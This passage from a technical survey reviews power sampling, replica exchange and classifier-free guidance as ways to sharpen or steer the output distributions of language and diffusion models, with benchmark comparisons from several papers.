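3. The sampler accepts the new version with probability min(1, R), where R = [p(new) / p(old)]^α × q(old) / q(new). Here p is the model's ordinary probability for the text, and q is the probability of writing that ending at temperature 0.25. If the sampler rejects the new version, the old one stays.
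4. After ten attempts, the model adds another block. The next ten cuts can fall anywhere in the longer text, including in earlier blocks.

The ratio q(old) / q(new) corrects for the low temperature, which already favours likely endings. With enough attempts at each stage, the method would sample from the power distribution. With ten attempts per stage, a 679-token answer requires generating about 8.8 times as many tokens as ordinary sampling.

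Karan and Du compared the sampler with GRPO, a standard form of reinforcement learning (RL) that rewards a model for correct final answers. They trained the GRPO models on mathematics problems only. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open model specialised in mathematics, the accuracies were:

| | MATH500 (mathematics) | HumanEval (programming) | GPQA (science) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 49.6% | 32.9% | 27.8% |
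| Low temperature | 69.0% | 51.2% | 35.3% |
| Power sampling | 74.8% | 57.3% | 38.9% |
| GRPO | 78.5% | 53.7% | 39.9% |

They conclude that sampling from the base model, the model before RL, can match RL without any training. These numbers support the claim fairly well, but a lower temperature alone gives between 68% and 77% of power sampling's gain. Power sampling's widest margin over GRPO, 73.2% against 13.4% on HumanEval with the small model Phi-3.5-mini, is due more to the training than to the sampler, because RL on mathematics had lowered that model's score from its original 21.3%.

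Power sampling also produced more varied answers than GRPO. Karan and Du measured this with pass@k, the share of problems that at least one of k attempts solves. GRPO's pass@k levelled off as k grew, while power sampling's stayed higher and matched the base model's at large k.

### Sampling or searching

Because the sampler revises an existing draft, it runs into the barriers that fresh samples avoid. Zhou, Mehrotra and Liu (2026), in another paper called *Reasoning with Sampling*, use a proof as an example. To switch proof strategies, the sampler has to cut the text before the point where the model chose its strategy, and a random cut rarely falls that early. Suppose an answer fills four blocks and the model chooses its strategy at token 20. Only about two of the 40 rewrites start early enough to change it. The rest revise details within the same line of reasoning.

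Zhou and colleagues instead cut where the model's uncertainty about the next token suddenly rises. Rewriting from the largest rises gave 0.63 distinct final answers per attempt, compared with 0.47 for the smallest. With these cuts, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH500 rose from 73.1% to 79.0%. They also prove that, in an idealised tree of equally good strategies, the number of steps their method needs grows with the number of decisions in a text. With random cuts, the number of steps grows at least in proportion to the text's length divided by the position of the first decision. Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Sample Where You Struggle*, likewise find that the power distribution differs from the base model mainly at a few clustered points of high uncertainty. Their sampler skips predictable blocks, which made it up to 12.6 times faster at similar accuracy.

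Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026), in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling When Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, argue that the problem goes beyond badly placed cuts. They examined three kinds of sampler and found that none reaches the power distribution on a realistic budget:

- They ran the Metropolis–Hastings sampler for 400 steps and compared it with a hill climber that drops the correction for q. As α grew, the sampler increasingly accepted rewrites just because they were likelier, and then it stopped moving.
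- Another method estimates the look-ahead factor from trial continuations. Their contributions differ by hundreds of nats, so the single likeliest continuation in effect determines the estimate.
- Power-SMC develops many texts in parallel, weights them, and periodically copies those with high weights. With 64 texts, the weights became so unequal within 64 tokens that the population was worth only about eight independent texts. At the end, the texts shared just six distinct openings. The log-probabilities of the results hardly depended on α.

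If the samplers are searching for likely text, a simple search should score about as well. Talwar and colleagues generated 16 texts at temperature 0.25 and, every 64 tokens, kept the four most likely and copied them. On MATH500, this best-of-N variant scored 70.0%, 76.9% and 45.6% on three models, while Power-SMC scored 70.6%, 76.9% and 46.6%. On GPQA, it was 1.5 to 3.2 points behind Power-SMC. An even simpler method scored slightly higher than Power-SMC on GPQA for all three models. It finishes all 16 texts and takes the one with the highest average log-probability per token.

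This is good evidence against Power-SMC, but Talwar and colleagues did not run the same comparison for Metropolis–Hastings. Zhou and colleagues ran it for their own version of Metropolis–Hastings. With about the same number of generated tokens, their version beat best-of-N at low temperature in five of six settings and at ordinary temperature in all six. Revising drafts therefore seems to help more than just choosing among independent ones, although a better search would also explain the result.

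### A closer approximation

The power distribution may not be worth reaching anyway. Talwar and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning models towards it. Fine-tuning changes the weights, so it isn't inference-time steering, but it allows the distribution to be tested without relying on a sampler. They rewarded each model for text to which the original model assigned high probability and penalised it for moving away from the original distribution. The power distribution is the exact optimum of this objective. They ran the models at temperature 1/α throughout, so the fine-tuning had to supply only the look-ahead factor.

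At α = 4, the results varied by model. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, already post-trained as an assistant, reached 78.4% on MATH500 and 41.0% on GPQA, compared with 75.4% and 35.1% at low temperature. Phi-3.5-mini gained two points on MATH500 and nothing on GPQA. The base model Qwen2.5-7B began giving answers too short to be useful.

The collapse fits the rule for mode weights. Each added token multiplies a text's probability by a number no greater than 1, and short answers leave little room for variety, so a mode of very short answers can take over once α is large enough, even if the model seldom used it before. In this case, sharpening moves the model to a different, unwanted mode. Talwar and colleagues point out that the inference-time samplers avoid the collapse because they fail to converge.

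Training a model toward the power distribution can avoid the collapse. *Sharpen Without Search* (2026) adds a penalty that keeps the trained model's next-token probabilities close to those of temperature sampling. The trained model generates one answer per question and achieves 94% of a 16-candidate sampler's gain on MATH500.

The fine-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct also show how sharpening affects variety. As expected, pass@k fell as α rose, but at α = 1.5 and large k it was higher than for the unsharpened model. Talwar and colleagues infer that mild sharpening brings out reasoning that the model can do but rarely samples. If so, sharpening gave more weight to a useful mode. But it could instead have removed unlikely tokens that derail otherwise sound solutions, and the pass@k results are consistent with both explanations.

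### When likelier texts lose the vote

A correct answer often has several derivations, and sharpening applies to the probability of each one separately. Suppose three derivations of the correct answer have a probability of 20% each and one derivation of a wrong answer has 40%. The correct answer leads 60% to 40%. Raising the probabilities to the fourth power and renormalising increases the wrong answer's probability to 84%.

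Yang, Sun and Ma (2026) show in *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers* that this can harm majority voting, in which a model answers a question several times and the most common answer is chosen. They drew eight responses per problem from each of three models on three benchmarks, then compared an equal vote with one weighted to match the power distribution at α = 4. For programs, which have no short answer to count, they used similarity between responses instead.

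The weighted vote did worse in seven of the nine settings. In the worst case, with a four-billion-parameter Nemotron model on olympiad mathematics, accuracy fell from 34.1% to 15.7%, while taking the first response gave 21.5%. In a representative setting, single samples became more accurate, with the average probability of a correct response rising from 0.433 to 0.464. But the vote became less accurate, as the right answer's average margin over the strongest wrong one fell from 0.132 to −0.072.

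Part of the loss may come from the small pool of responses. At α = 4, one of the eight can easily receive almost all the weight, so the vote effectively picks the most likely response. Yang and colleagues checked whether weighting agrees with repeated power sampling, and the final answers matched on 99.55% of 1,118 questions. But they weighted candidates that Power-SMC had already produced in that check, whereas the main experiment weighted ordinary samples.

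The same α can have a mild effect on the output for one prompt and nearly collapse it for another, because the effect depends on the variance of the log-probability. For α only slightly above 1, the KL divergence between the sharpened and original distributions is about (α − 1)²/2 times that variance.

### Does reinforcement learning only sharpen?

Karan and Du's comparison bears on whether a sampler with no information about the goal could replace RL. In principle it could if RL only sharpens what the base model already does, but not if RL shifts probability to strategies that the base model disfavours.

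Some evidence supports the sharpening account. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examines 29 school-level mathematics problems that a small model got wrong under greedy decoding and right after RL. The base model solved every problem within 64 attempts, and a single attempt succeeded 23.5% of the time. RL had therefore increased the frequency of solutions the base model could already produce. This is compatible with sharpening but doesn't establish it, because a reward can also raise the probability of individually unlikely solutions.

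*Select and Improve* (2026) trained models on worked examples that reasoned forwards, backwards or in a mixture of both. The model with mixed training at first chose a strategy at random and was wrong about half the time. RL then improved it on all types of problem, because the worked examples had taught it both strategies. Sharpening would have favoured whichever strategy produced less varied text.

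*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) provides a more direct test, applying Karan and Du's sampler to Qwen3-4B-Base on problems from AIME, a hard American mathematics exam. With this sampler, the model scored 9.6% on the 2024 problems and 13.8% on the 2025 problems, no better overall than greedy decoding at 16.7% and 13.3%. The RL version of the model scored about 23% on both. The share of responses that ended in repetition was 13.1% with the sampler, up from 6.7% with ordinary sampling. Repetitive text is highly predictable, so a search for likely text can end up in the kind of loop that Farid studied.

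Zhang and colleagues then generated text with the base model and replaced its token with the RL model's only where the two models' most likely tokens differed, which happened at about 4% of positions. This raised accuracy on 120 AIME problems from 10.0% to 18.4%, close to the RL model's 19.3%. Forcing only the opening word "Alright", which the RL model usually began with, gave 13.2%. When they kept that opening but used the base model's most likely token at the later points of disagreement, accuracy reached only 14.7%. Most of the gain therefore came from tokens that a lower temperature would have made less likely relative to the base model's top token. The true power distribution might still give them a higher probability through the look-ahead factor, and results from a sampler that hasn't converged can't rule this out.

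In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) argue that RL can also build strategies. They trained a small model on an artificial grammar in which they could check every step, then applied RL that rewarded only correct final results. They made the harder problems too long to solve one step at a time within the token limit. Even with 1,024 attempts per problem, the original model solved only 17.5% of these problems overall and none at the two hardest levels. After RL, the model reliably solved problems at those levels within 16 attempts. It had learned to combine several known steps into valid shortcuts and to reuse them. Training only on the model's own successful attempts produced far more invalid shortcuts, because the model copied every step in them, including the wrong ones.

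Qwen3-4B showed a similar result on simplifying logical circuits. The original models must have given the new solutions some probability, or RL could not have found them. But a sampler that starts from the base model can't practically reach a solution that fails to appear in 1,024 attempts, unless the few texts that express it are each so likely that sharpening lifts them above everything else.

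## Replica exchange between sharper and flatter samplers

A sampler that revises a draft, such as Karan and Du's, can get stuck in one line of reasoning. Replica exchange, or parallel tempering, runs flatter samplers alongside the sharp one and swaps drafts between them. The sharp sampler can then receive a draft from another mode instead of having to reach that mode through its own revisions. The physicists Robert Swendsen and Jian-Sheng Wang introduced the idea in 1986 to simulate spin glasses, which are disordered magnets with many separate low-energy states. Charles Geyer adapted it for general statistical use in 1991.

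Swaps help a sampler cross between modes, but they don't change the weights of those modes in the sampler's target distribution. Replica exchange therefore can't make a different persona dominant unless the user also changes the target.

### How a swap works

The method needs a ladder of target distributions, from flat to sharp, with one sampler, or replica, on each rung. For a language model, the rungs can be power distributions with increasing values of α. Each replica holds one text. It revises that text by local moves, such as Karan and Du's cut-and-rewrite step, and accepts or rejects each revision according to its own α. Every so often, two neighbouring replicas propose to exchange texts. The sampler accepts with probability

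min(1, exp[(α_sharp − α_flat) × (log p(x_flat) − log p(x_sharp))])

where x_flat and x_sharp are the texts on the two rungs before the swap. This is the Metropolis–Hastings rule applied to the pair, and the unknown constants Z cancel again.

In this example, the flat replica uses a power of 2 and the sharp replica a power of 4. If the flat replica's text has a log-probability of −120 and the sharp replica's has −118, the exponent in the acceptance probability is 2 × (−2) = −4, so the sampler accepts the swap about 2% of the time. If the flat replica's text has −117 instead, the exponent is +2, and the sampler always accepts. The sampler therefore accepts every proposed swap that moves a likelier text to the sharp replica, but only occasionally accepts one that moves a less likely text there.

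Those occasional moves in the wrong direction keep the distributions correct. A sampler that accepted only improvements would be searching for the most likely text. In the long run, having the −120 text on the flat rung and the −118 text on the sharp one is e⁴, or about 55, times as common as the reverse. The sampler accepts about one in 55 proposals to leave the common arrangement and every proposal to leave the rare one, so equally many swaps go each way and neither rung's distribution changes. This holds for any pair of texts, because the rate of accepted swaps in each direction is proportional to the smaller of the two arrangements' probabilities.

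### Texts change modes, but the weights stay

The same balance holds between modes. Suppose again that mode A has a weight of 0.7, spread evenly over 1,000 outputs, and mode B has 0.3, spread over 10. One replica samples at α = 1 and the other at α = 2, where B has 95% of the weight. In the long run, the cases in which the replicas are in different modes look like this:

| Flat replica | Sharp replica | Share of the time | Swaps accepted | Accepted swaps as a share of all proposals |
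|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | 66.4% | 2.3% | 1.55% |
| B | A | 1.55% | 100% | 1.55% |

Out of 1,000 proposals, about 15 move the sharp replica from A to B and about 15 move it back. The sharp replica still spends 95% of its time in B.

Swaps can nevertheless change the output a user sees. If the sharp replica's first draft comes from ordinary sampling at temperature 0.5, it is in A 84% of the time. It might stay there with local moves alone, but swaps allow it to reach B. The preference for B comes from the choice of target, and the swaps only help the sampler get there.

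A user who wants another persona has to choose a target that favours it. In the wallet example, the evil persona has a weight of 5%, and an accurate sampler will produce it 5% of the time however many swaps it makes. Tilting the target by a factor of 171 towards every evil answer raises that to 90%. A ladder could then run from the ordinary model to the fully tilted one:

rung target ∝ p(x) × exp(β r(x))

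Here r(x) scores the answer, and β rises from 0 on the lowest rung to 1 on the highest. The swap rule is the same, with β in place of α and r(x) in place of log p(x). If r is 5.1 for evil answers and 0 for others, the sampler always accepts a swap that moves an evil answer from the lowest rung to the highest and an assistant answer the other way. It accepts the reverse swap 0.6% of the time. When the evil mode has a weight of 5%, drawing fresh answers and keeping mostly the evil ones would work just as well, so a ladder would be worth the computation only for rarer modes.

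### Parallel Power Tempering

Theodoropoulos, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Explore Broadly, Reason Sharply*, apply replica exchange to the power distribution. Their method, Parallel Power Tempering (PPT), uses between three and six replicas in its main experiments and builds up the texts in blocks:

1. Every unfinished replica adds a block of tokens, sampling at a temperature of 1/α for its own α.
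2. Each replica revises its text with a cut-and-rewrite step.
3. The sampler proposes swaps between neighbours, starting with the two flattest rungs. It carries out each accepted swap before proposing the next, so a text can climb several rungs in one sweep.
4. After several rounds of rewriting and swapping, the replicas add another block. At the end, the sampler returns the text on the sharpest rung.

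The swaps take almost no time because the sampler has already stored the log-probabilities they require. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, Qwen3-8B spent 37.2 seconds per problem on rewriting and 0.037 seconds on swaps. Running four replicas in parallel took only 3% longer than running one, but used 3.7 times as much memory for stored activations. With Qwen3.5-9B, three replicas took 72% longer than one. The method still generates a lot of text, with Qwen3-8B producing about 89,000 tokens per problem on MATH500 and 349,000 on GPQA.

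PPT also corrects an error in Karan and Du's released code, where a rewrite can't run past the end of the text it replaces. Once the sampler accepts a shorter text, its local moves can't restore the old length. The exact Metropolis–Hastings rule would reject such one-way moves, but the code can accept them, so probability shifts towards short texts. Swaps can't fix this because they only exchange existing texts. PPT lets every rewrite run to a fixed horizon, a maximum length that all replicas share, and fills the space after a finished text with blanks.

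Theodoropoulos and colleagues illustrate the error with a model that writes either "a" or an end marker, each with probability one half, up to a limit of two tokens. At α = 2, the correct probability of stopping immediately is two thirds. Starting from a two-token text, ten updates with the fixed horizon bring the sampler within 0.006 of the target in total variation distance. Without that correction, the distance is 0.46 and still growing. The uncorrected sampler eventually gives half its probability to an unfinished one-token text, which should have none. A fault in the sampler can therefore add weight to a mode of short answers even if the target doesn't favour it.

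### Narrow ladders

Neighbouring rungs must be close together, or they will rarely swap. For small gaps, Theodoropoulos and colleagues approximate the acceptance rate as

2Φ(−d/√2)

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The quantity d is roughly the gap between the powers multiplied by the standard deviation of the log-probability. If that standard deviation is 5 nats, a gap of 0.2 gives an acceptance rate of 48%, and a gap of 1 gives 0.04%.

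The powers start with a constant ratio between neighbours and are then adjusted until all pairs swap about equally often, because a single pair that seldom swaps would slow exchange along the whole ladder. On MATH500 and HumanEval, this spacing gave higher accuracy than random, evenly spaced or constant-ratio powers.

The resulting ladders are narrow. For the Qwen3 models on MATH500, the powers were 2.35, 2.5, 2.7 and 2.9. Even the flattest replica therefore sampled from a strongly sharpened distribution and explored much less than an unsharpened model would. Extending the ladder down to a power of 1 at the same average ratio would require about 16 rungs in total.

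Texts probably climb these ladders slowly, too. With Qwen3-8B on MATH500, the acceptance rate for proposed swaps was 20%. The paper's formula assumes that every swap has the same chance of acceptance. At 20%, it gives an average of 25 sweeps for a text to get from the bottom rung to the top, but the run had only 20. Texts with unusually high probability climb faster, so good ones may still reach the top in time, but the replicas can't mix thoroughly.

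### How much the swaps add

PPT had the best or joint best accuracy in all 15 of the main comparisons, which covered two Qwen3 models on six benchmarks and Qwen3.5-9B on three. For Qwen3-8B, the results included:

| | MATH500 | GPQA | HumanEval | AIME 2024 and 2025 | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 83.9% | 55.8% | 84.9% | 72.7% | 48.1% |
| Low temperature | 84.6% | 54.5% | 87.2% | 73.0% | 48.4% |
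| Karan and Du's sampler | 82.2% | 57.6% | 90.7% | 73.3% | 53.5% |
| Power-SMC | 84.1% | 58.0% | 90.2% | 65.0% | 53.6% |
| GRPO | 86.4% | 53.0% | 93.3% | 74.0% | 54.1% |
| PPT | 88.0% | 60.1% | 94.9% | 78.3% | 58.4% |

With Qwen3.5-9B, PPT scored 85.9% on GPQA, 93.3% on AIME and 84.9% on LiveCodeBench. The much larger GPT-5 had similar scores of 85.4%, 95.0% and 84.6%. PPT's results were less consistent on four other models. On LiveCodeBench, Qwen2.5 scored 9.3% with PPT, 15.1% at low temperature and 16.9% after GRPO.

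These comparisons change several things at once. To isolate the effect of the swaps, the researchers ran the same replicas without swaps, keeping the powers and token budget the same, and returned the text with the highest log-probability. Allowing swaps raised accuracy in all six tests, by 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points. For Qwen3-8B on MATH500, Karan and Du's sampler scored 82.2%, the replicas without swaps 86.0% and PPT 88.0%. About a third of the improvement there therefore came from the swaps, and the rest came from longer rewrites, additional replicas and different settings.

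Six gains out of six are fair evidence that swapping helps, although the gains are small. AIME has only 60 problems in the two years combined, and PPT's score on it had a standard deviation of about 2.5 points between runs. A single replica given at least as many tokens as PPT still scored lower, reaching 54.9% on LiveCodeBench, for example. In majority voting, however, independent samples from the ordinary model slightly outperformed PPT on MATH500 (90.3% to 90.0% with Qwen3-8B).

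None of these scores shows whether swaps brought in new strategies. A swap can also give the sharp replica a cleaner version of its current argument, which would raise accuracy without any move between modes.

### Ladders over length, noise and reward

The rungs can differ in text length instead of sharpness. *Recipes for Steering and Scaling LLMs via Sampling* (He, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses this design, with the same power on every rung. A swap removes the last chunk of up to 192 tokens from the longer text, adds a new chunk to the shorter one, and exchanges the two texts. New openings enter at the short end and move up the ladder. This suits a model that chooses its strategy early, because the sampler can try another strategy without undoing a finished solution.

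At α = 4, replica exchange raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH500 from 68.5% with low-temperature sampling to 74.6%. A particle method similar to Power-SMC reached 77.0% on the same budget. Generating several answers and choosing the most likely one also beat replica exchange. But replica exchange produced more varied answers, and with enough attempts it solved more problems at least once than the particle method did.

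He and colleagues also derive swap rules for targets tilted by a reward and for the product of two models' distributions. They tested a tilt towards text the model was confident about. Accuracy rose to 77.4% with a moderate tilt and fell to 76.9% with the strongest. They suggest that a strong tilt moves the target too far from the texts the model proposes, which lowers the acceptance rate. A strong tilt towards a rare persona could have the same problem.

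*CREPE* (He, Jeha and colleagues, 2025) applies replica exchange to diffusion models, which typically generate an image by starting from random noise and removing it in steps. The replicas sit at different noise levels. To propose a swap, the sampler adds noise to the cleaner image and removes noise from the other until each reaches the other's level, then accepts or rejects the result. On a standard measure of mismatch with real images, CREPE scored 1.79 with 512 samples, compared with 1.96 for a particle method. With eight samples it was slightly worse than the particle method, at 1.92 against 1.85, because the early samples still depend on the starting point.

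CREPE also works on text generated by a masked diffusion model, which starts with every token hidden and fills in the text over several steps. In one experiment, the model was asked for positive or negative text, with guidance to strengthen the request. CREPE and a particle method, both aiming at the same guided target, mostly achieved similar sentiment accuracy, though CREPE's accuracy dropped in one setting, possibly because it kept refining a bad sample. CREPE's text was more fluent, with up to five times lower perplexity, a measure of how improbable a language model finds the text. Replica exchange therefore improved the quality of the samples, while the guided target determined their sentiment.

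*Parallel Tempering Initial Sampling in Inference-Time Reward Alignment* (Kim and Lee, 2026) swaps an image model's initial noise between replicas. Its method, PATHS, uses the same kind of tilted ladder as the wallet example. All replicas favour noise that leads to high-reward images, but the flatter ones do so more weakly. Without swaps, a sampler can get stuck after, for example, placing two of four requested objects correctly, because any large change makes the image worse before it makes it better.

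Oh and colleagues compared PATHS with the best of four unlinked chains, giving each method 1,000 reward evaluations. On difficult prompts that asked for a specific number of objects, PATHS had an average counting error of 1.73, compared with 2.46 for the unlinked chains. On easy prompts, PATHS did worse, with an error of 0.96 compared with 0.76. On difficult prompts that tested object placement, the two methods had almost the same layout accuracy, but PATHS scored much higher on image preference. The benefit seems to depend on how hard it is to find good starting points.

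Language models can use a reward ladder as well. *A Probabilistic Inference Approach to Inference-Time Scaling of LLMs* (Puri, Sudalairaj et al., 2025) describes a particle filter that develops many partial solutions in parallel, scores each with a reward model, and samples the ones to continue according to their scores. With 64 samples, it raised Llama-3.2-1B's accuracy on MATH500 from 26.8% with greedy decoding to 59.6%, compared with 52.8% for the best competing search method.

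Puri and colleagues also describe a version in which hot and cold chains swap states, but they tested only several chains run for a single iteration each. On 100 questions, chains of 16 particles gave better results overall than one large filter. This supports splitting the budget across several chains but provides little evidence about the value of swapping.

None of these five works applies replica exchange to personas. The sentiment experiment comes closest, but a change of tone is much smaller than a change of character.

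### When swaps can't find the mode

Longer texts reduce the overlap between rungs. If the tokens contribute roughly independently to the log-probability, its standard deviation grows with the square root of the length. A text four times as long then needs gaps half as wide, and so about twice as many rungs. CREPE's swaps are one way to deal with poor overlap, since they alter each sample as it moves to its new rung.

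A harder problem arises when one mode is much narrower than another. Woodard, Schmidler and Huber proved in 2009 that, for a mixture of normal distributions with unequal spreads, the time parallel tempering needs can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions. Flattening, which is meant to make modes easier to reach, also moves probability from narrow modes to wide ones, so the flat replicas may almost never visit a narrow mode that matters on the sharpest rung. Standard convergence checks can miss this, because all the replicas may look settled even if none has found the mode.

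Suppose a model has two modes, the texts within each mode are equally likely, and the wide mode's entropy is 0.1 nats per token higher. Suppose also that the modes have equal weights at α = 2. At α = 1, the narrow mode then has a weight of about one in 22,000 for texts of 200 tokens and one in 485 million for texts of 400 tokens. A replica at α = 1 would therefore rarely find the narrow mode, although the replica at α = 2 should spend half its time there.

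Theodoropoulos and colleagues prove that PPT eventually converges to its target under mild conditions, but the proof doesn't guarantee a useful speed. With four replicas and a limit of 8,192 tokens, the guaranteed reduction in error is at most one part in 4.5 quadrillion per round. Actual convergence may be far faster, but after a short run, the modes' weights can still mainly reflect where the replicas started.

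A tilted ladder would have the same difficulty with a rare persona. Its flattest rung is the unsteered model, which produces the persona only as often as its original weight implies. A weight of 5% is enough, but at one in a billion the replicas would probably never produce a first example to pass up the ladder, unless the reward also favoured texts that partly matched the persona.

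## Guidance in diffusion models

Unlike replica exchange, which leaves the target distribution unchanged, guidance alters it by strengthening a condition, such as a class label or a prompt. Researchers have described its effect on modes most precisely for diffusion models, which generate images, because simple cases have exact solutions. In those cases, changing the condition moves the model to different content, while strengthening the same condition mostly favours modes that were already more probable.

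### From noise to an image

To a diffusion model, an image is a long list of numbers. Training mixes a real image x₀ with random noise ε, for example as

xₜ = (1 − t) x₀ + t ε

so that t = 0 is the clean image and t = 1 is pure noise. The network learns to estimate the clean image from the noisy one. Many clean images could have produced the same noisy one, and the best estimate is their average.

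To generate an image, the sampler starts from pure noise. At each step it moves the noisy image slightly towards the estimated average and lowers t. At first the average is a blur of everything the image could become. As the noise falls, fewer possibilities remain, and the average sharpens into one picture.

Papers usually describe the same step in terms of the score, the gradient of log p(xₜ), which points in the direction that makes the noisy image more probable fastest. The score equals [(1 − t) × average − xₜ] / t², so a network that computes the average also gives the score.

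In the common deterministic version of the sampler, all the randomness comes from the starting noise. Each mode therefore has a basin of attraction, which is the set of starting noises that lead to it. The mode's weight is the probability of drawing a starting noise from that set.

### The guidance formula

Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, trained one network to work both with and without a class label, by dropping the label from a random share of the training examples. The sampler combines the two resulting scores:

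guided score = unconditional score + ω × (conditional score − unconditional score)

The guidance scale ω sets how strongly the label influences sampling. At 0 the sampler ignores the label, at 1 it uses the ordinary conditional model, and above 1 it extrapolates beyond the conditional model.

On small ImageNet images, raising ω from 1 to 5 increased the Inception Score, which is higher when a classifier labels the images confidently, from 54 to 260. FID, which measures how far generated images are from real ones, fell from 1.8 to 1.55 at ω = 1.1, then rose to 26 at ω = 5. The images became clearer examples of their class and less varied.

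The formula looks like a tilt. At any one noise level, the guided score belongs to a distribution proportional to

p(x | y) × [p(x | y) / p(x)]^(ω − 1)

where y is the condition. This favours images that are more typical of y than of images in general. But the finished images don't follow this distribution, because adding noise to a tilted distribution gives a different result from tilting the noisy ones. Jiang and Ma (2026), in *Analytic Distribution of Classifier-Free Guidance for Schedule Design*, derived the exact correction for the deterministic sampler. It multiplies the tilted density by

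exp(−½ ω(ω − 1) ∫ g² ‖conditional score − unconditional score‖² dt)

where the integral follows the path that leads to the image and g² is the rate at which the noising process adds noise. An image loses probability if the two scores disagreed strongly along its path.

Their test case has ten possible outputs, spaced evenly around a circle, and a condition that makes four neighbouring points twice as likely as the other six. An exact tilt would keep those four equally likely at any guidance scale ω. In 200,000 samples, the rarest of the four appeared 67% as often as the most common at ω = 3, but only 10% as often at ω = 9, where the two outer points had nearly disappeared. Guidance therefore changed the balance between modes in a way the tilt doesn't predict.

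### Early guidance chooses the mode

Jin, Shi and Gu (2025), in *Stage-wise Dynamics of Classifier-Free Guidance in Diffusion Models*, explain how this happens by dividing the sampling run into three stages. Their theory makes three assumptions:

- Images in general follow a single normal distribution with mean 0 and a standard deviation of 1 in every direction.
- Images that fit the condition follow a mixture of normal distributions, with weights πₖ, centres μₖ and the same standard deviation σ, which is below 1.
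- Noise enters as in the formula for xₜ above.

While the image is still nearly all noise, it holds almost no information about its mode. The best conditional estimate is then the weighted average of the centres, μ̄ = Σₖ πₖμₖ, and the best unconditional estimate is 0. Guidance combines them into a target of ωμ̄. The first theorem states that, for any ω > 1, there is a first stretch of the run in which

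E‖guided xₜ − ωμ̄‖² < E‖unguided xₜ − ωμ̄‖²

when both runs start from the same noise. Guided images are on average closer to the scaled-up average. That point is also further from the origin, so the numbers in the image grow, which Jin and colleagues connect to the garish colours of strongly guided pictures. If μ̄ is 0, meaning that the condition has the same average as images in general, this early pull disappears.

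The second stage begins when the modes become distinguishable. Jin and colleagues take two modes with centres equally far from the origin and π₁ < π₂. They prove that there is a region, depending on the weights, centres and σ but not on ω, from which the sampler always ends in the weaker mode:

π₁ N(xₜ; (1 − t)μ₁, sₜ²) > π₂ N(xₜ; (1 − t)μ₂, sₜ²) for the rest of the run

where sₜ² = t² + (1 − t)²σ². However strong the guidance, it can't pull an image out of this region. Jin and colleagues conclude that guidance is neutral in the middle stage. The theorem is a little weaker than that, since it protects a core of the weaker mode's basin and leaves open whether the rest of the basin changes with ω.

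The weaker mode loses images because fewer reach its basin. A companion result is that, for any k > 1, every image inside a ball around kμ̄ at a certain early time ends in the stronger mode. The ball's radius is k(π₂ − π₁)/2 times the distance between the centres. Stronger guidance pulls images towards a point with a larger k, where the ball is bigger. If the modes have equal weights, the radius is zero, so the result implies no bias towards either.

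### Late guidance tightens it

By the third stage, each image is close to one mode. Take two noisy images x and z near the same centre. The last theorem states that guidance brings them closer together than the ordinary conditional model would:

‖guided xₜ − guided zₜ‖ < ‖unguided xₜ − unguided zₜ‖

Near a narrow mode, the conditional score pulls samples towards the centre, and guidance strengthens that pull. For a condition with only one mode, under the same assumptions, a full guided run shrinks the standard deviation from σ to σ^ω. With σ = 0.5 and ω = 3, that is 0.125, while an exact tilt would give 0.32. Guidance therefore sharpens a mode more than its formula implies.

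### Experiments with guidance schedules

The theory predicts that early guidance reduces variety between modes and late guidance reduces variety within them. Jin and colleagues tested this on the image model Stable Diffusion 3.5, using guidance scales of 3 and 9 and, in some runs, switching between them after 10 of the 50 steps. For the prompt "A view of a bathroom that is clean", a high scale throughout or only early on gave mostly large windows and cool colours, while starting with the low scale gave more varied layouts and colours. For a prompt about a parked bicycle, strong early guidance made nearly all the bicycles face the same way. These results match the prediction, but the evidence is sample images for a few prompts, with no count of how often each layout appeared.

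To test the late stage, they started runs from identical noise, added small random disturbances after a fifth of the steps, and measured how much the finished images differed. The mean squared difference was 0.0103 with a constant guidance scale of 3, and 0.0025 with a scale of 3 at first, 1 in the middle and 5 for the last 40% of the steps. Both schedules average 3, so total guidance doesn't explain the fourfold drop. But the second schedule also had weaker guidance in the middle, and the figures come from a single prompt about a futuristic city.

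Jin and colleagues then built a schedule that starts weak, peaks halfway and ends weak. With ten sampling steps, the results were:

| | Constant, ω = 3 | Varying, average 3 | Constant, ω = 9 | Varying, average 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted human preference (higher is better) | 0.894 | 0.859 | 0.223 | 0.932 |
| Mismatch with real images (lower is better) | 28.3 | 27.9 | 39.0 | 30.3 |
| Diversity (higher is more varied) | 1.066 | 1.092 | 1.081 | 1.223 |

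The schedule clearly helps at high guidance scales, but this supports the theory less than it seems to. Under constant guidance, measured diversity didn't fall between ω = 3 and ω = 9, although the theory predicts that it should. The diversity score may count distortions as variety, a problem that Jiang and Ma point out in a similar measure. Increasing the number of steps from 10 to 20 at ω = 9 shrank the schedule's diversity advantage from 0.142 to 0.030, so most of the gap at 10 steps came from taking large steps with strong guidance.

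At an average guidance scale of 7, diversity was 1.221 when guidance peaked 20% of the way through sampling and 1.162 when it peaked at 80%. One might expect the opposite if early guidance removes modes, but the diversity score combines variety between modes with variety within them, so it can't show whether this happens.

Other work also favours weak guidance at the start. Jiang and Ma used their correction term to derive a schedule that concentrates guidance at intermediate noise levels. A simplified version raised the ratio between the rarest and most common preferred points on the circle from 0.10 to 0.81 at ω = 9. In *Initialization is Half the Battle* (2026), choosing better starting noise recovered modes that strong guidance otherwise suppresses, at every guidance scale tested from 3.5 to 7.5. This is consistent with the starting noise largely determining the mode.

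### Do the other modes survive?

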